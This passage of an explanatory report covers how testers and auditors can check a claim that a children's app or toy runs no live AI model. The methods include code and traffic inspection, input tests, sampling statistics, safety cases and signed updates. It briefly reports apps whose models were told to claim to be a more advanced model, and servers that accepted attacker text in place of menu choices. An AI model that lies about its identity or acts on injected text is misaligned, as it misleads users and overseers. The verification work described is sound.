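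The remaining 2,453 apps, or 64%, advertised AI but showed no trace of it. Some of their makers may have been exaggerating, and others presumably ran the model on a server. Liu and colleagues report that their tool recognised 91% of AI components in these apps, but they measured this on components they had extracted from the apps, so the figure doesn't account for models that leave nothing in the app. Since most of the apps that advertised AI showed no trace of it, a search that finds nothing can't confirm a maker's claim that an app has no AI.

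Scrambled code is another problem. Many developers replace the meaningful names in their programs with gibberish to deter copying, which makes tools that rely on those names much less useful. In a typical app that Liu and colleagues examined, about 12% of file names were scrambled. The maker can quickly solve this by providing the original code.

### Models in the operating system

Two obvious ways to check that an app has no live model are to look for a model file and to see whether the app works without a network. An app can now pass both tests and still run a live model every time a child taps the screen.

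Apple's *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025) introduces a language model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that comes with the operating system. Apps can call it with a few lines of code, even offline, without increasing their size. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes a similar system service on Android called AICore.

A search can still find the code that calls the system's model, so the tester should look for these calls by name. On Apple devices, the call doesn't show where the model runs, because by 2026 Apple also offered developers a model on its own servers and a way to plug in other companies' models. The location doesn't matter for this claim, since a call to any of these models would refute it.

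There is also an easy test that needs no code. The system models run only on fairly recent devices, so the tester can install the app on an older phone that doesn't have one. If the dragon-and-castle feature disappears, a model was probably writing the stories. If it still works, the tester should also turn off the network, because Google lets developers switch automatically to a cloud model when the phone's own model isn't available. A story that still appears came either from storage or from a model inside the app, and a search has a reasonable chance of finding such a model.

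### Traffic and servers

If the app stops working when the network is off, the tester still can't tell whether it uses a live model. The maker may be keeping its 300 stories on a server to save space, or a model may be writing stories there.

Watching the app's traffic can help reveal a live model. A direct connection to an AI company's server is strong evidence of one, but the company may offer other services, so the tester should also find out what the app sends. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined which models various web applications used. Because some applications had renamed their models or didn't mention them, the study recorded traffic while the applications were generating text and searched it for words such as "model" and "llm".

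But many apps never contact an AI company directly. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the app sends requests to the developer's own server, which then calls the model. From the phone, this can look exactly like fetching a stored story. The app's code may not reveal the model either. *Towards Real Smart Apps* (2023) left cloud AI out of its automatic search because developers can give any name to the function that contacts the server.

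The timing of the traffic may hint at a live model. Live models often send text a few words at a time, which can leave a recognisable rhythm even when the text is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that identified models from the gaps between pieces of text. A tester who sees this rhythm has good reason to investigate. Its absence doesn't rule out a live model, because the server could wait until the story is finished and send it all at once.

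Another approach is to question the model itself. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for services that resell access to language models, whose customers can't directly see which model is answering. The test asks factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. It flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with the model they were supposed to provide. But the test requires a way to put questions to the model, and an app with only a dragon and a castle doesn't have one. Removing the text box therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a live model is still there.

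(Asking a chatbot what it is doesn't work either. Ibrahim and colleagues found two apps whose makers had instructed the model to say it was a more advanced one.)

If an app needs a server, only an inspection of that server can confirm that no model runs. The inspector would read the server's code and component inventory, list every outside address the server contacts, and ask for the maker's bills from AI companies. The most convincing step is to repeat the network-off test on the server, by blocking all its connections to other companies and checking whether children still get their stories. If they do, any model must be running on the maker's own machines, where the inspector can search for it.

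The inspector must also confirm that this is the server customers use. A good start is to compare the fingerprints of stories from the inspected server with the fingerprints of stories received on an ordinary phone.

### No free-text input

This is the easiest claim for an outsider to refute. The tester lists every way a user could enter words, picks a nonsense phrase such as "purple giraffe 4172", and tries to get it into the product using each one.

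| Channel | Test |
|---|---|
| Text boxes, including names, search, feedback and parents' settings | Open every screen and try to type the phrase |
| Speech | See whether the app asks to use the microphone, or open the toy and look for one |
| Pictures | Submit a photograph of the phrase written on paper |
| Files | Upload a file with the phrase as its name |
| Accounts from other services | Sign in with an account whose display name is the phrase |
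| Requests to the server | With the maker's permission, send the phrase in place of a menu choice and see whether the server rejects it |

If the tester can enter the phrase anywhere, the product has free-text input, even if the words never reach a model. Some makers will want to claim only that users' words don't reach the model. To check that, the tester needs to get the maker's records of everything the model received and search them for the phrase.

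The last row of the table matters because restrictions often exist only on the screen. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 181 Android apps that used language models, 68 of which limited how much a user could type. They could get around the limit in 63 of the 68 because the server didn't check the input's length. A menu can have the same weakness. When a child taps the dragon, the app may send the word "dragon" to the server, which passes it to a model. If the server accepts any other words in place of "dragon", an attacker could send the model their own text, even though the app shows only a menu. Only four of the 181 apps restricted topics by limiting or removing users' input. Ibrahim and colleagues got past the restriction in some of them, but four apps are too few to show how often menus fail in this way.

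The repair is easy. The app sends the number of the chosen picture, and the server rejects anything that isn't a number on its list.

These tests cover only what users enter. If a live model also reads web pages or other people's reviews, the maker has to list those sources separately, since a tester with a phone can't see what the server reads.

### How much a clean sample shows

Testers usually can't examine everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the items is bad and a tester checks n of them. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves open is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

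(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is also where the limit of one in 740 for Woebot's 2,207 generated replies came from.

| Random items checked, all clean | Fault rate is probably below | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
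| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

In the first row, a tester who reads for 25 hours without finding a bad story can say only that the rate of bad stories is probably below 1%. A library of 10,000 stories could still contain almost 100 bad ones.

A tester can't read the 30,000 stories required in the last row, because that library has only 10,000. A rate below one in 10,000 would mean that the library has no bad stories, and sampling is a very inefficient way to show that. If there is one bad story, a tester who reads n of the 10,000 has an n in 10,000 chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, she must read 9,500, which is almost as much work as reading them all.

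In a small library, a reviewer can check every item. Somebody who reads all 300 bedtime stories in an app has read the whole set rather than a sample, so the formula doesn't apply to those stories. It would apply if she wanted to predict how many of next year's stories will be bad. The only uncertainty left about the current stories is whether she missed a problem while reading.

That uncertainty affects samples too. If a reader notices only a share s of the bad items she reads, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). The doctors who checked AI drafts caught about a third of the faulty ones. With s = 1/3, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate of bad items is below 3%. Planted errors can provide an estimate of s. By the same rule, a reader who finds all 50 planted errors probably misses fewer than 3/50, or 6%, of errors like those.

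If the sample contains one bad item, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for a sample of 300. The maker should fix whatever let the item through, and the tester should then draw a new sample. The maker shouldn't delete the bad item and report that the other 299 were clean.

The tester has to choose the items at random, because the calculation is only valid for a random sample and the maker might pick its best ones. If every story is equally likely to be chosen, the sample estimates the share of bad stories in the library. To estimate the share of readings that go wrong, the tester has to choose stories in proportion to how often children open them, so a rarely opened story hardly affects the result.

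A tester could easily collect 30,000 replies from a live model, but the result would hold only for the kind of prompts she used, and only until somebody changed the model or its instructions. Sampling is unnecessary when a computer can test every item against an exact rule, as it did with the entries in the collision-avoidance table.

### A safety case for "no live AI"

By now the maker may have a component inventory, a fingerprint list, a server report and a clean sample, but these don't show why the product is safe. The maker can show that with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

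The argument linking evidence to a claim matters as much as the evidence. For example, finding no model files on a phone supports the claim that no model runs on it only if there is reason to think the search would have found any that were there. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example, written for an AI system, in which evidence supports a claim directly, with no argument in between.

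Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines the main parts of the usual notation. A goal is a claim that needs support, a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to it, a solution is a piece of evidence, and an assumption is something the argument takes as true. For the story app, part of the safety case might look like this:

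- Goal: no child sees a story that an editor hasn't approved.
- Strategy: consider separately the stories in the app, the stories on the server and the stories in updates.
- Solutions: the fingerprint list, the matching review records, and a test in which the app refused an altered story.
- Assumption: nobody except the editor can add a story to the list.

A good safety case also records the doubts that remain. Specialists call these defeaters, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats their presence as a sign that an argument is incomplete. One defeater here is that the editor may click "approve" without reading. The maker can respond by planting errors and reporting how many the editor catches. Another is that a programmer may know the editor's password, which would undermine the assumption that only the editor can approve.

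The example above shows that an editor approved each story, but not what happened to the harm. A safety case for a product without a live model should therefore have to state whether each hazard was eliminated or moved, and where it moved to. Medical device makers already have to do something similar. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that this risk-management standard requires manufacturers to check that their safety measures don't introduce new risks or affect other ones.

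For each hazard that it claims to have removed, the maker would answer five questions:

1. What is the hazard, and who could it hurt?
2. Where could the same harm enter now?
3. Who controls that place?
4. What evidence shows that their control works?
5. How much risk is left, and who has accepted it?

Suppose the story app's maker says it has removed dangerous advice by removing its chatbot. Parents can judge that claim if the maker gives specific answers, though they may not like them. The maker might answer that dangerous advice could hurt any child who copies it, and that such advice could now enter when a model drafts the stories. The editor controls that stage. She caught 45 of 50 planted errors, so she probably misses about one bad draft in ten. The managing director accepted that risk in March.

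An outsider can refute such a statement by finding a route it leaves out. If the maker also buys stories from a studio whose drafts skip the editor, the second answer is wrong and the rest of the argument fails.

A small company may not know how to look for these routes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyze the hazards of an app that recommends walking trails. The model suggested 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, for less than two dollars. One was that the app might send people to a trail in hazardous conditions. They didn't test whether the list was complete, and people still had to decide which hazards deserved attention, but a two-person company could do this kind of analysis in an afternoon.

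English healthcare already uses safety cases for ordinary software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes two standards, one for makers of health software and one for organisations that use it. Every maker and organisation must appoint a senior clinician as its safety officer. They keep a log of each hazard, its possible effects and the measures against it, and they turn the analysis into a safety case. A hospital or doctor's surgery considering the software can ask for the maker's documents, and the maker should provide them. The process starts from what could hurt a patient, so it suits a symptom checker with stored answers as well as one with a live model.

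People don't always follow standards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a 2026 study of the reasons for low compliance in the NHS, and NHS England consulted that year on improvements to both standards. Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that everybody signs without questioning it. The best protection is probably to give the document to someone whose job is to find the missing route.

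### Checks after release

All these results describe the product on the day of the test. The maker can change it the next morning.

Digital signatures give some control over which stories reach the app. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the app uses a matching public key to check that the update came from the maker unaltered. This stops a stranger from adding a story, but the maker can still sign a bad one. It is better to use two keys, so that a programmer signs the code, the editor signs the list of stories, and the app shows a new story only if the editor's signature covers it. The signatures must cover what the server sends as well as updates to the app, or the maker can swap the stories without updating the app.

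When another company runs the product, the customer can hold one of the signing keys. According to NEDA, Cass added a generative feature to Tessa without the charity's knowledge. If NEDA's website had shown only replies the charity had signed, the dieting advice wouldn't have appeared.

Contracts should also require the supplier to notify the customer in writing before it adds a model, replaces a component, moves to another server or sells the business. The notice should identify which of the three claims the change affects, so that a charity's staff don't have to work out what "upgraded conversation engine" means. Hong and colleagues count upgrading a model without a thorough analysis as an unsafe action in itself.

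Google says that AICore keeps the phone's model up to date, so an app that uses that model may start to behave differently even though neither its maker nor its suppliers changed anything. A maker that uses the system's model for something minor, such as choosing the next stored story, should also repeat its tests after operating system updates.

Most repeat tests take little effort because a computer can run them. After each update, and on a few unannounced dates, the tester compares the new version with the old one and looks for new libraries, new server addresses, new requests to use the microphone, and stories that aren't on the list. If any of these turn up, the tester should run the slower checks.

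When a maker removes a live model from an existing product, the tester should also install the last version that had the model and confirm that nothing responds. Ibrahim and colleagues found two apps that were no longer in Google's app store but whose servers still answered requests. Old copies of a chatbot app may likewise keep working after the maker has announced that the chatbot is gone.

### Who can run each check

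| Check | Who can run it | Does the developer have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the app on an old phone with the network off | Anyone | No |
| Looking for text boxes, microphones and cameras | Anyone | No |
| Searching the app for models and libraries | A security researcher | No, but the original code makes the search more reliable |
| Watching the app's traffic | A security researcher | No |
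| Comparing stories with the fingerprint list | Anyone with the list and some technical skill | Yes, to supply the list |
| Reading a random sample | An expert in the subject | Yes, unless the tester can open every item |
| Checking review records and planting errors | An auditor | Yes |
| Inspecting the server and what its model receives | An auditor or a regulator | Yes |
| Challenging the safety case | A buyer, a regulator or an outside expert | Yes |

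Parents can't insist on checks that need the maker's cooperation, but organisations that buy or sell the product can. An app store could require a fingerprint list before it lets a children's app advertise that it has no live AI, and a hospital could require a server inspection before it signs a contract. If a maker refuses, its claim may still be true, but a buyer has no reason to pay extra on the strength of it.

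Checking the toy with three hundred stories on a memory chip requires the least cooperation from its maker. A laboratory can buy one in a shop, open it, confirm that it has no microphone or radio, copy the chip and listen to every story. The maker can put a different chip in the next batch, so the laboratory should buy another toy next year.
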